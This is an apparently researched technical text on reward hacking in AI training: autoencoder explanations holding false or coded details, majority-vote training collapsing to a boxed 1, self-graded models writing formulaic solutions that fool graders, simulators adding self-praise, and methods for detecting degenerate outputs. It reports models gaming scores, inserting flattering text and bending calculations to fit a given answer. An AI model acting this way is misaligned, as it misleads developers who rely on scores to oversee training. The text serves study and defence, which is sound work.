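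The explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect reconstruction, but only about 2 percent of their specific claims were grounded (4.2 percent with the most lenient threshold and 1.6 percent with the strictest). Paraphrasing the explanations hardly affected the score, but hiding their content words lowered it drastically. The reconstructor was therefore relying on the gist of the explanation.

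The 2 percent is a lower bound, as Dingeto says. In a control where the activation was known to contain a certain topic, the method detected it in only 28 percent of cases. If the method misses grounded details at the same rate, the true share would be 7 or 8 percent, which is still small. The figure also measures whether the reconstruction depends on a detail, not whether the detail is true, so a correct name counts as ungrounded if replacing it makes no difference to the reconstruction.

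Training therefore never penalises a false name that scores the same as the correct one. The activation itself may be part of the problem in this case, because simple decoders, called probes, recovered specific facts from it about a third as accurately as they recovered the gist. A verbalizer that always writes in detail has to fill in the missing details.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, reached a similar result by comparing whole explanations. The reconstructor from one released autoencoder was used to pick which of two explanations better matched an activation. It picked the activation's own explanation over one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same explanation with one false claim added or substituted, it picked the original 60.2 percent of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of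 6.7 points, this is hard to distinguish from guessing.

Denamganaï attributes the gap to the training objective, which compares each reconstruction with a single activation and never requires an explanation to rule out a similar but false one. One weakness of the experiment is that it treats the verbalizer's unedited explanations as true. If some already contained false claims, adding another might have made little difference. The rival explanations also covered only claims that could be checked against the conversation, and none about the model's internal reasoning.

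It is unsettled whether training increases the rate of unsupported claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that the rate rose as reconstruction improved when the same training recipe was applied to three open models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed flat in their models. Neither study found the decrease that would be expected with better reconstruction if the score rewarded true details.

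### Private codes in a controlled test

Denamganaï found no sign of a private code. Having an uninvolved model rewrite an explanation moved it only 2.1 percent of the way to another activation's explanation. Dingeto found private codes, but in a much simpler setting. Small models processed stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, so the correct value for every blank was known. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on false words. In the affected blanks, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true ones by 30 to 80 percentage points.

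To confirm that these words were a code, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had not been trained on the verbalizer's output. The share of grounded claims in the affected blanks fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent. True claims stayed grounded, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse. One code used a blank whose value the model had not yet processed when the activation was recorded. The verbalizer had no access to that value, but the word it put there still carried other information to the original reconstructor.

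The two kinds of failure need different tests. If changing a claim has no effect on the score, the score ignores that detail. Swapping in a different reconstructor can reveal false words that help only the original verbalizer and reconstructor. So far, the clearest evidence for codes in readable text comes from Dingeto's templates. Dingeto also saw a possible sign of them in Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text, where 48 percent of the words its verbalizer stated were grounded but only 6 percent were true. In the released systems, the failure is mostly that the score ignores details.

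### Proposed repairs

The most direct fix is to reward true claims. For example, a developer could add a bonus for each name or number in the explanation that also occurs in the source text. This would penalise "Wearing my white jacket", but a verbalizer could still combine real names into false statements. The bonus also can't cover claims about the model's internal reasoning, because they can't be checked against the source text.

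Dingeto tried rewarding grounded claims instead. The reward went up, but performance on the independent test didn't improve. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units counted in the reward. Denamganaï proposes, but doesn't test, adding a comparison with false rivals to the training objective, so that an explanation would have to distinguish the right account from similar wrong ones.

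In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report extensions that reduce the number of false claims and use activations from several layers and positions. They also find that scores on all their evaluations improved early in training, but extended training could lower performance on some of the tests of whether the explanations help an investigator.

Dingeto's solution, RECAP, changes the model under study. The model is trained alongside small predictors that must recover chosen content, such as certain words, from its activations. This forces the model to keep that content in a form that a simple probe can read. A separately trained probe can then check the explanation. In the template setting, new verbalizers stated the chosen content almost perfectly and no codes appeared.

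The table gives results for Pythia-160M. Each probe figure is the chance that the probe ranks a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. In the last row, an adversary replaced true words with false ones, choosing the replacements that best preserved the reconstruction score.

| Measure | Without RECAP | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the verbalizer's stated words that were true | 0.06 | 0.44 |
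| Probe's ranking of true above false claims | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| The same after adversarial edits | 0.51 | 0.95 |

The adversary removed about 87 percent of the penalty that a false word would otherwise have caused in the reconstruction score. The edits don't change the activation that the probe reads, but that isn't enough, since the probe did no better than guessing without RECAP. The activation must also hold the content in a form that a probe can decode, which RECAP provides.

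RECAP protects only the content that developers choose in advance. For other words, the probe did no better than without RECAP. Developers also have to build it into the model's training and keep it running, since the benefit fades within a few hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning. RECAP shows what a model stores, not what it uses to reach its answers.

Even with RECAP, more than half of the words the verbalizer stated were false, and the gap between grounded and true words narrowed only from 42 to 33 percentage points. When the probe was set to recover the same share of the words present, about 80 percent of the words it reported were correct. A developer would learn more about this kind of content from the probe than from the English explanation.

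## Scores based on the model's own agreement or judgement

Many requests have no reference answer, no test to run and no original to reconstruct. Developers can still score answers by sampling several and measuring how far they agree, or by asking a language model to grade them. Both methods are inexpensive and work on almost any text, but a model can learn to produce consistent answers or get high grades without getting better at the task. Earlier examples had the same weakness, such as GPT-2's falling perplexity on its own text and the confidence scores that made models more sycophantic.

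### Rewarding the most common answer

Shafayat and colleagues' training loop gives each of 32 solutions to a problem a reward of 1 if its final answer is the most common one, and 0 otherwise. The average reward on a problem is therefore the share of solutions that end in the most common answer, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when all 32 agree. A model that solved every problem correctly would earn this maximum, but so would a model that answered "1" to every problem. The vote would not correct the second model, because the update uses rewards above or below the average to make solutions more or less probable, and all of this model's solutions would have the same reward.

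Agreement is a useful signal because correct solutions end in the same answer, while mistakes tend to produce different ones. It misleads when one wrong answer is more common than the correct one. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer A 40 percent of the time, the correct answer B 35 percent and the wrong answer C 25 percent. In a large enough sample, A wins the vote, and a filter that keeps only the winning answer would cut accuracy from 35 percent to zero in one round. Reinforcement learning has the same effect more slowly. It gives A a weight of +0.6 in the update and gives both B and C a weight of −0.4, even though B is correct. With 32 samples, B would win the vote roughly a third of the time by chance, but A would still win more often, and the average update would favour A.

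A gentler rule keeps each answer with a probability equal to its share, which is the chance that another sample agrees with it. This resembles the growth rule for selection, except that an answer's score rises as the answer becomes more common. The table shows what happens to the three answers under this rule.

| Round | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
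| 1 | 46.4% | 35.5% | 18.1% |
| 2 | 57.5% | 33.7% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 73.2% | 25.1% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 89.4% | 10.6% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 1.4% | 0.00% |

B even gains a little in the first round, because its score of 0.35 is just above the average of 0.345. After *t* rounds, each share is proportional to the initial share raised to the power 2ᵗ, so a wrong answer with a lead of five percentage points is enough to eliminate the correct one.

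The same process can look successful across a whole set of problems. Suppose that on 60 of 100 problems, the correct answer is the model's most common one, given 40 percent of the time, and on the other 40 it is the second most common, given 35 percent of the time. Average accuracy starts at 38 percent. Once the model always gives its most common answer to each problem, accuracy is 60 percent, which is what the original model would have scored by majority vote. But the model no longer produces the correct answer to the other 40 problems, however many times a user asks.

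### Early gains and a sudden collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on three collections of problems and tested it on problems from other competitions. For comparison, they ran the same training with rewards based on the true answers.

At its early peak, the model trained on its own votes was about twice as accurate as the original, whichever collection it had learned from. On two collections, it matched the best results of training with true answers. On DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, it reached 75 percent of the accuracy that training with true answers eventually produced.

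During training on DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply, while the model trained on true answers kept improving. As accuracy fell, the reward jumped and the model's probabilities moved abruptly away from the original model's. The same thing happened on another of the collections when training continued past two passes.

After 1,200 updates, the model answered 1 to every problem. One problem asked how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5; the answer is 8. The original model worked out that it had to consider the squares of numbers up to 44, but ran out of space before it reached an answer. The collapsed model wrote "espionage—" and then a 1 in the box for the final answer. Its solution to another problem consisted of "drained," the boxed 1, and "Zac MemoryStream".

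The reward explains the boxed 1. The stray words are harder to explain, but the score depends only on the final answer, so the surrounding text can change in any way without lowering the score. Training included a Kullback–Leibler penalty for moving away from the original model, but its coefficient of 0.001 was evidently too small to keep the text readable. The outputs are plainly degenerate and still get full marks from the vote, though they don't sound confident.

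In the worked case above, the model settles on the most common answer to each problem, but the real model gave one answer to all problems. This is probably because a model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update on one changes its answers to the others. A smaller experiment supports this. Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on just 30 competition problems and tested it on the same ones. For nearly every problem, it settled on a single response, yet accuracy stayed high. They suggest that on so few problems the samples soon agree and the updates stop, whereas a steady supply of new problems keeps the updates going until the model finds a shortcut that works for all of them.

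They also tried two remedies that need no correct answers. One was to take the votes once, from the original model, and store the winners as fixed pseudo-labels. Training then remained stable, and accuracy was about as good as with fresh votes. A model that always answers 1 gains little, because it earns a reward only where the stored answer is 1. However, training can't correct a stored answer that is wrong.

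The other remedy was to train only on the one-third of the DAPO problems where the original model's samples agreed most. The model didn't collapse in three passes over these problems, and it was about as accurate as a model trained with true answers on the full collection. This may be partly because the average reward soon settled around 0.9, which left little to gain from a shortcut. Shafayat and colleagues warn that longer training could still end in collapse. Training only on easy problems also leaves out the hard ones, where people are least able to supply the answers.

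### Keeping rival answers in play

Developers can also resist collapse by rewarding variety. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculate how strong such a reward has to be, analysing one question at a time. They use "exploration" to mean anything in training that keeps the model's probabilities spread over many answers.

Their simplest case has *n* possible answers, where *n* is at least 3. The reward for an answer is the chance that another sample agrees with it, and exploration pulls all the answers towards equal probability with strength *c*. The outcome depends on two boundaries:

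- If *c* is below 1/*n*, one answer takes over, and it is almost always the one that was most common at the start.
- If *c* is above *n*/(4(*n* − 1)), all the answers end up equally common.
- Between these values, either outcome is possible, depending on the starting probabilities.

With three answers, the boundaries are 0.333 and 0.375. When the shares start at 40, 35 and 25 percent, the wrong answer A takes over if exploration is weak. If exploration is strong, the correct answer B ends at 33 percent, slightly below its starting share. Hwang and Hwang prove that exploration that treats all answers alike preserves their order, so B cannot win at any strength. Correcting a wrong majority requires information from another source.

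For the majority-vote reward they study a bonus for rare answers. If an answer appears *N* times in a group of *G* samples, each of those samples gets an extra *b* × ln(*G*/*N*). Close to collapse, a typical group has one dissenting sample. The dissenter gets no reward for agreement but a bonus of *b* × ln *G*. Each of the others gets 1 plus the tiny bonus *b* × ln(*G*/(*G* − 1)). The dissenter comes out ahead if

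b > 1 ÷ ln(G − 1)

which is 0.514 for groups of 8 and 0.291 for groups of 32. This assumes that the developer adds the bonus to the reward at the start. GRPO, a widely used method of reinforcement learning, divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. A bonus added after that division has to be two to three times as large to keep a varied model from collapsing.

Hwang and Hwang tested these conditions on real language models, but only small ones. In the most realistic test, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 128 problems in groups of 8. They counted a problem as collapsed if a single answer made up at least 95 percent of the samples. Without a bonus, between 66 and 79 percent of the problems they tracked had collapsed after 200 updates. With a bonus of 0.6, just above the predicted threshold, at most 2 percent had collapsed in all six runs. When the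 same bonus was added after the division, it was below the threshold for that placement, and 62 to 77 percent collapsed.

The bonus prevented collapse but didn't make the model more accurate. A single sample was correct 36.5 percent of the time with the bonus and 48.1 percent without it. At least one of 32 samples was correct on 71 percent of the problems with the bonus, compared with 56 percent without it, but the extra correct answers are useful only if something can identify them. When a separate grading model picked the best of 32 solutions, accuracy was 56.9 percent with the bonus, 52.6 percent without it and 60.3 percent for the model before any of this training. Hwang and Hwang chose the problems so that the initial majority answer was wrong on half of them, so voting would probably do better on an ordinary set.

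Their theory also leaves out the interaction between questions. In a second test, a model answered 64 multiple-choice questions, each with ten options. Its answers to most of the questions settled on the same letter, much like the boxed 1, and some switched from one dominant letter to another. Neither would be expected if the answers to each question developed independently.

### Asking a model whether the answer is right

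A language model used as a grader can score any text, while a vote needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or letters. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) show a language model a problem and a solution, ask "Is the answer correct?", and use the logarithm of the probability that it outputs "Yes" as the reward. They don't give the grader the true answer. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, graded its own solutions to grade-school mathematics problems.

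The model's accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent and stayed close to that of a model trained with true answers. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a model can learn from its own grades even when it makes many mistakes.

When Rentschler and Roberts continued the training well beyond this point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and had little to do with the problems. Some stated the final answer repeatedly, and some contained phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts compare this to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever statement they are given.

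In one problem, a customer has ordered food for $15 and wants to know how much more he needs to spend to reach $18. The correct answer is 3, but the model gave 12 before doing any calculation. It then wrongly added up the order to $18 and finished with "18 − 18 + 12 = 12". The text is laid out like a careful solution, with numbered steps and a statement of what the problem asks for, but the 12 in the calculation comes only from the answer it is supposed to justify.

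Using several graders didn't help much, since this protects against a weakness only if the graders don't all share it. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the scores of the model in training and three others with fixed weights. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy eventually collapsed in the same way, because the model found formulas that most of the graders accepted.

The wording of the question put to the grader also matters. In another experiment, the training problems included the correct answer, and the test problems included a random wrong one. Models that had learned to get the answer right tended to produce arguments for whatever number they had been given. One problem asked for a program's total downloads over three months and supplied the false answer 540. The model correctly calculated 366, then changed the third month's figure from 126 to 300 to reach 540, so its solution contradicted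 itself. A model trained with true answers behaved the same way, so self-grading wasn't the cause. When the grader was asked instead whether the solution led logically from the question to an answer, right or wrong, the trained model solved over 80 percent of the test problems despite the false hints.

### Outputs that praise themselves

A model can also influence a grader by describing its own output as good. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports this in models that simulate software environments. For example, such a model predicts what a terminal would display after a given shell command. A language model judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The reward is the average rating multiplied by 5, so it ranges from 5 to 25.

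The simulators learned to add praise such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" or to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. A real terminal displays nothing after a successful `mkdir out`, so a simulator that predicted "Directory created successfully and all properties verified" would be wrong because it added a reassuring message.

The Qwen Team used three remedies:

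- For some of the data, a program checks the prediction and gives it either 0 or 25 points. Praise can't affect this part of the reward.
- The judge's instructions distinguish between types of content. Where only one output is possible, the judge has to look for an exact match, and praise earns nothing.
- A program extracts the predicted output before grading, so the judge never sees the model's reasoning or any praise in it.

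The third remedy doesn't cover praise inside the prediction itself, where the example above occurred. The first may also be weaker than it sounds, because the judge's ratings and the program's checks contribute to the reward in a ratio of 9 to 1. If that ratio is a weighting within each score, failing the check lowers the score by 2.5 points, while praise that lifts the judge's average rating from 3 to 4 raises it by 4.5. The developers say that the remedies reduced the problem, but they don't report the effect of each one separately, so it is hard to tell which are necessary.

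They also tried asking the judge only whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. Training with this reward made almost no progress because the judge rejected too many good predictions. When a prediction was nearly identical to the real output, the judge had no sound basis for choosing between them. A vague question can therefore fail as a reward even before a model learns to exploit it.

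### Training a grader on its own grades

If graders are the weak point, developers may want to train better ones, but this can also become a self-training loop. In *RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a model checks responses against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria. A copy of the model then scores the model's reasoning, and this score is the reward. After every update, the copy receives the new weights.

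In the first version, the copy also gave "yes" or "no" verdicts, and the reward was the share that were "yes". In the second, it gave a single score from 0 to 4. The table shows how the two versions changed between steps 10 and 100 of training, with both rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Copy's output | "Yes" verdicts by the grader | Reward | Grader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "no" | 73.0% → 79.1% | 0.47 → 0.70 | 72.9% → 73.0% |
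| Score from 0 to 4 | 70.7% → 69.5% | 0.48 → 0.66 | 72.4% → 78.7% |

The first version raised the reward by half, but the grader learned nothing. Liu and colleagues explain that the grader and the copy have the same weights, so an update that makes "yes" more probable in the grader's verdicts also makes it more probable in the copy's, and every extra "yes" from the copy adds to the reward. Changing the format to a numerical score broke this link, though Liu and colleagues don't claim that it rules out every shortcut.

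The improved version still got worse if training went on too long. The next table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B before training, at the best checkpoint (around step 130) and at the end (step 200). The first two rows cover tasks similar in style to the training data, and the others cover new tasks.

| Test | Before | Best | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard criteria, accuracy | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
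| Full rubrics, accuracy | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Medical answers, accuracy | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Professional tasks, accuracy | 73.1% | 74.7% | 71.5% |
| Summaries, correlation with human ratings | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

A developer who tracked only the hard criteria would have trained to the end and got a grader that was worse for almost every other purpose. Checking the format of the verdicts would not have revealed the problem, because the loop already excludes malformed outputs from each update, and a correctly formatted verdict can still be wrong.

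The decline was much smaller in the two other models. In one, which has 27 billion parameters, accuracy at choosing the better of two responses even rose from 80.6 to 81.9 percent after the best checkpoint. This kind of loop therefore risks deterioration but does not always cause it.

Liu and colleagues also tried a majority vote as the reward for training the grader. The grader's accuracy on the hard criteria rose from 60.8 percent before training to 65.3 percent, then fell to 56.5 percent by the end. Accuracy rose and fell in the same way in the mathematics experiments, although here the answers were judgements about text.

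### Judging whether a copy stays in character

Fidelity sometimes means resemblance to a character. Developers who want a new model to speak like an old one could ask the old model whether it recognises itself in the new one's output. A small experiment described in a forum post suggests that the answer depends heavily on how they ask.

The experimenters fine-tuned GPT-4o to adopt a mystical persona that describes itself as "awakened". The persona then helped specify 50 conversations for training other models to imitate it. It also wrote all 50 test prompts for the imitations, ranging from questions about identity to everyday requests. The original and an imitation answered each prompt, and the original had to pick the answer that fitted its own identity, without being told which model had written which.

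With the first wording, the model preferred the answers of an imitation built on Llama, a different family of models, 74 percent of the time. The experimenters concluded that it was attracted to exaggerated versions of itself. They then reworded the instructions to ask which answer was its own and to warn against caricature. With the new wording, the model picked its own answer over the imitation's in 26 of 50 cases, the same as in a control where both answers came from the original model.

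Another comparison makes it doubtful that this shows an excellent imitation. Against ordinary GPT-4o with the persona's instructions and no special training, the original picked its own answer only 11 times out of 50. A result that far below 25 would be very unlikely if it couldn't tell the two apart. It evidently detected a difference but usually mistook GPT-4o's answer for its own.

With 50 probes, a score of 52 percent has a standard error of about 7 points, so the experiment could easily miss moderate differences. The experimenters also didn't train anything on the judge's choices. If they had used the first wording in a loop that kept the winner of each pair, and the 74 percent preference had held, the share of exaggerated answers would have grown by a factor of almost 1.5 per round while such answers were rare. A persona could become a caricature this way while its fidelity score went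 up.

### A few correct answers

All these scores lack information from outside the loop, and adding even a small amount can help a lot. The simplest use is to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 percent of the DAPO problems, about 174, with their true answers. Accuracy on these problems peaked at almost the same point in training as accuracy on the other tests, so stopping there preserved nearly all of the gains.

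Liu and colleagues did something similar with 100 prompts for which people had verified the correct verdicts. They combined two quantities into one index:

V = (A + 2(1 − e)) ÷ 3

where *A* is the grader's accuracy and *e* is the average error in the copy's scores, as a fraction of the scale. The error counts double because training depends on the difference between two scores, and both can be wrong. For Qwen3.5-9B, the index peaked at 0.742 near step 130, even though the grader's accuracy on those same prompts was still rising. With so few prompts, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.685 to 0.797. The choice of stopping point was steadier than this suggests, since repeating the calculation on parts of the data gave step 130 or 140 each time.

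Stopping early doesn't fix the flaw in the reward. Rentschler and Roberts addressed it by giving the grader the correct answers to a fraction of the training problems before it judged the solutions. Accuracy remained stable during long training when they did this for 10 percent of the problems, and declined slightly but didn't collapse when they did it for only 1 percent.

Rentschler and Roberts think that the true answers anchor the grader's standard of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help, because it heavily penalizes a solution when the grader is confident that it is wrong. In an invented example, a formulaic wrong solution gets a "Yes" with probability 0.99 from a grader without the true answer and 0.001 from a grader with it. The rewards are −0.01 and −6.9. If the grader has the answer 1 percent of the time, the average is −0.08. A sound solution that always gets a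 probability of 0.95 has a reward of −0.05, which is still higher. If the grader gave sound solutions only 0.90, their reward would be −0.11, and 1 percent would no longer be enough. The share of true answers that a developer needs therefore depends on how much the grader underrates sound solutions.

These results come mostly from problems where correctness is easy to define. A grade-school mathematics problem has one integer as its answer, and a grader that has that integer will rarely make a mistake. Some shell commands are nearly as easy to grade, because a developer can store the expected list of files. An explanation of how `ls -t` sorts files is harder to grade, because people would first have to agree on which statements are correct and which are empty. Experts could then need many hours to grade even 1 percent of a large training set.

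## How to catalogue and detect degenerate outputs

Two experts can learn a lot from a few hundred well-chosen outputs, even if they can't grade a whole training set. They record in a catalogue the kinds of nonsense a model produces, how common each kind is and which scoring methods it passes. Developers can then write detectors, which are programs that search the remaining outputs for those kinds of nonsense.

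### Which outputs to read

The sample should cover every generation of the model, with the same requests and sampling settings each time. Otherwise, harder requests or a higher temperature could explain an apparent rise in nonsense. Within each generation, the developer divides the outputs into score bands and draws a random sample from each band.

The top-scoring band needs a larger sample than its size would suggest, because those are the outputs the next model trains on. The readers also need some outputs from the lower bands for comparison. If a kind of nonsense is just as common there, the score doesn't favour it.

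Oversampling distorts the totals, so the developer has to weight each band by its size. In an invented example, a generation has 10,000 outputs, 1,000 of them with full marks. Readers check 300 of these and find flag spam in 30, then check 300 of the other 9,000 and find it in 3. The raw share is 33 out of 600, or 5.5%, but the estimate for the whole generation is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%. If the filter keeps only outputs with full marks, about 10% of the next model's training data will be flag spam.

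The sample also has to be large enough to include rare faults. If 1 percent of outputs have a fault, the chance that *n* random outputs contain no example of it is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, this must be no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1

Readers need to check 299 outputs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that occurs in 1 percent of outputs. For a fault that occurs in 0.1 percent, they need 2,995. These numbers assume that readers recognise every case they see. If they recognise only 80 percent, they need 373 outputs for the 1 percent fault. One example is also a weak basis for defining a new class. For a 95 percent chance of seeing five examples of the 1 percent fault, readers need a little over 900 outputs, even if they recognise every case.

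These numbers apply to each band of each generation. With five generations of three bands each, each reader would have to read 4,485 outputs, which takes about 37 hours at half a minute per output. Readers can save time by starting with only the top band of the first and last generations, and reading the rest if those two differ.

### Labelling without the score

Both readers see the request and the output, but not the score or the generation. A reader who knows that a command got full marks may look harder for a reason behind its odd flags. The developer should also mix in some human-written commands. If the readers label several of those as flag spam, their threshold is probably too strict.

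When nonsense is rare, simple agreement between readers looks better than it is. Two readers who each labelled a random 2 percent of outputs as nonsense would agree on 96 percent of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two readers each label 2 percent of the outputs as nonsense and agree on 98 percent of the outputs, kappa is only 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Each reader has labeled as nonsense only half of the outputs that the other did.

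After the first batch, the readers discuss their disagreements and revise the classes. Some outputs will fit none of the three kinds, like the command that deleted `/dev/null`. The readers put these in a class called "other". When several of them have something in common, the readers define a new class and recheck the earlier outputs. They then label a fresh sample to estimate frequencies, because they shaped the definitions to fit the first one.

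Each class gets an entry in the catalogue. The entries below are invented, including the frequencies.

| Kind | Example | Result of the test | Measure it passes | Share in generations 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag spam | `ls -l -a -R -s -t -S -r` for "list files, newest first" | Six surplus flags, one useful flag, wrong order | Recall of the reference flag | 0.5%, 1.9% |
| Contradictory command | `mkdir out; rmdir out` for "make a folder called out" | The second step cancels the first | Exit status of zero | 0.3%, 0.4% |
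| Confident gibberish | "The -t option normalises each file's temporal gradient…" | Neither reader could restate it | Perplexity under the model that wrote it | 0.2%, 0.9% |

### From hand inspection to rules

Ye and colleagues worked in a similar way when they looked for empty tests on EvoMap, the network where AI agents publish solutions for one another. They read 1,000 validation commands, noted the recurring ways of avoiding a real test, and turned each into a text pattern. Their program then classifies a command in four steps:

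1. An empty command is trivial.
2. A command that matches one of the patterns is trivial. An example is `assert.equal('x','x')`, which compares a value with itself.
3. Any other command passes if it contains a testing keyword, such as `assert`, outside quotation marks.
4. A command that is still undecided is trivial if it has fewer than ten characters and begins with a word like `true` or `exit`. Otherwise it passes.

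The second step must come before the third because `assert.ok(true)` contains a testing keyword but tests nothing. Ignoring text in quotation marks prevents a command from passing just by printing the name of a testing tool.

The rules are deliberately cautious. A Gene, EvoMap's general guide to a type of task, counts as trivial only if all of its commands are trivial. Ye and colleagues therefore treat the share of Genes that the patterns caught as a lower bound. They also ran the remaining commands in an empty container, and the patterns alone had caught 88 percent of the trivial Genes found by the two methods together.

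They base their claim that the rules avoid false alarms on how specific the patterns are. A second hand-labelled sample would measure the false-alarm rate. Some choices are also debatable. For instance, the program treats `npm run lint` as trivial, although this style check can fail on badly written code. A sample of 1,000 commands can also miss rare tricks. A trick that appears in 0.1 percent of commands has a 37 percent chance of being absent.

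### What models write when nobody gives them a topic

A catalogue can also compare models. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) collected 256,000 texts from 16 open models in four families. Each model received an opening with no topic, such as "Actually," or a single punctuation mark, without the usual formatting that marks text as a conversation, and then generated up to 4,096 tokens.

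They called part of a text degenerate if it met three conditions:

- It consists of a phrase of at least 10 characters.
- The phrase occurs at least five times in a row.
- The repetitions make up at least 5 percent of the text.

This definition covers only loops, one of several faults this catalogue would record. By this definition, 6.8 percent of the texts contained degenerate passages, with rates ranging from 1.9 percent for the DeepSeek models to 10.3 percent for the Qwen models. The repeated phrases also differed. The last column shows how many of the degenerate texts included "feel free to", "thank", "best regards" or "let me know".

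| Family | Average length of the repeated phrase | Share with a polite phrase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 42 characters | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek | 143 characters | 0.6% |
| Llama | 218 characters | 14.6% |
| Qwen | 250 characters | 27.8% |

A detector for loops of polite phrases would thus catch more than a quarter of Qwen's cases but almost none of DeepSeek's, so developers need to test detectors on the model they will monitor.

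The rule's 10-character minimum also affects what ends up in the catalogue. GPT-OSS often repeated very short pieces of formatting, which appear there as doubled phrases. A seven-character piece therefore has to occur ten times before it counts, while a phrase of at least 10 characters needs only five.

In more than 96 percent of cases, the loop continued until the model reached the length limit, so reaching the limit is an easy-to-check first sign of trouble, although long, sensible answers reach it too. Kwon and Zou also set aside 3.8 percent of the texts because the model that labelled topics returned "unknown" or "failed". Those texts would be among the first to read for a catalogue of nonsense, since a text with no identifiable topic could be gibberish.

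The percentages don't apply to ordinary use, because with the conversation markers in place, the models tended to reply to the same openings by asking what the user wanted. The experiment also didn't train any model on its own text, so it shows how to compare models but not how nonsense develops over generations.

### Detecting flag spam

The simplest detector looks up each flag in a table of those the utility accepts. Language models can build such tables from manuals. *Caruca* (2025) describes a system that extracts a command's flags, their values and the type of each value, such as a whole number or a file path. With a table, a program can also count flags correctly, treating `-lah` as three flags and `-a --all` as one.

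*The Command Line GUIde* (Kasibatla, Medleri Hiremath and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn the manual pages of 20 common utilities into grammars, which are formal rules for valid commands, and then tested the grammars on 8,653 commands collected from the web. On average, a grammar accepted 89.8 percent of the commands for its utility. The figure was 96.3 percent for `ls`, but 64.6 percent for `tail` and only 52.9 percent for `head`.

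`head` and `tail` caused trouble because people write `head -8` to see the first eight lines of a file, a form the manual pages don't mention. Adding it by hand raised the figures for both commands to about 97 percent. The grammar for `find` rejected 18.3 percent of commands because its flags can form long logical expressions.

These rejections approximate the detector's false alarms, though some of the collected commands may have been faulty. Kasibatla and colleagues wanted to build graphical menus, so they didn't test how many invented flags the grammars would catch. At least one grammar would have missed some, because its rule for one `split` flag accepted everything that came after the flag.

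Even a program's own help text can be incomplete. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding tool, accepts the value `default` for one of its flags, although the error message for a wrong value omits it from the six permitted values listed. If a flag is missing from the table, the detector should run the command in an isolated system before treating the flag as invented.

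Most flag spam uses real flags, which a table can't object to. Ragsdale and Boppana (2025), in *ShIOEnv*, measure whether the flags and other arguments of a command do anything. Their program runs the command, then runs shortened versions of it with some of the arguments removed. It compares the printed output, the error messages, the exit status and the changes to the system. The score is

(weight of the shortened versions that behave differently) ÷ (weight of all shortened versions)

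and versions that keep more of the arguments have more weight. In their example, `uname -a -s -r` prints information about the system, and `-a` already includes what the other two flags print. There are seven ways to remove at least one flag. The three that keep `-a` change nothing, so the score is about a half.

The number of shortened versions doubles with each added argument, so for long commands the program tries 64 of them at random. With 12 arguments, that is 1.6 percent of the possible versions, but the average error in the score is only about 0.03.

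This method finds flags that have no effect, but most surplus flags in flag spam have an effect that nobody wanted. In the seven-flag `ls` command, removing any flag except `-t` changes the output in an ordinary folder. If the program counts all those changes, the command scores about 0.99, close to the maximum. To catch this command, a detector needs the request, so that it can count the flags that a short command for the same job wouldn't include.

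False alarms arise when a sensible flag happens to have no effect. Suppose the command is `grep -i glass notes.txt`. The `-i` flag makes the search ignore case, which changes nothing if the file contains only lowercase letters. Running the command in several folders reduces such alarms. Ragsdale and Boppana point out that low-scoring commands can be ordinary user behaviour, and they recommend keeping some in a training set.

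They tested the score by training small models to predict what a command would do, rather than by asking people whether the commands were overloaded. A model trained on commands that scored at least 0.5 predicted the result exactly for 48.2 percent of test commands, compared with 35.9 percent for a model trained on lower-scoring commands. Flags without effect evidently make poor training data, which is a reason to detect them even if they are only part of the problem.

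### Detecting contradictory commands

A detector can catch flags that exclude each other by using a list of forbidden pairs. Some of these pairs can be taken from POSIX manuals, which put a vertical bar between mutually exclusive options, and a language model can extract others from ordinary documentation. *ProphetFuzz* (2024), which looks for security flaws by testing risky combinations of options, reports 643 constraints between options for 52 programs, about 12 per program. A developer would still have to check which of these constraints are true exclusions.

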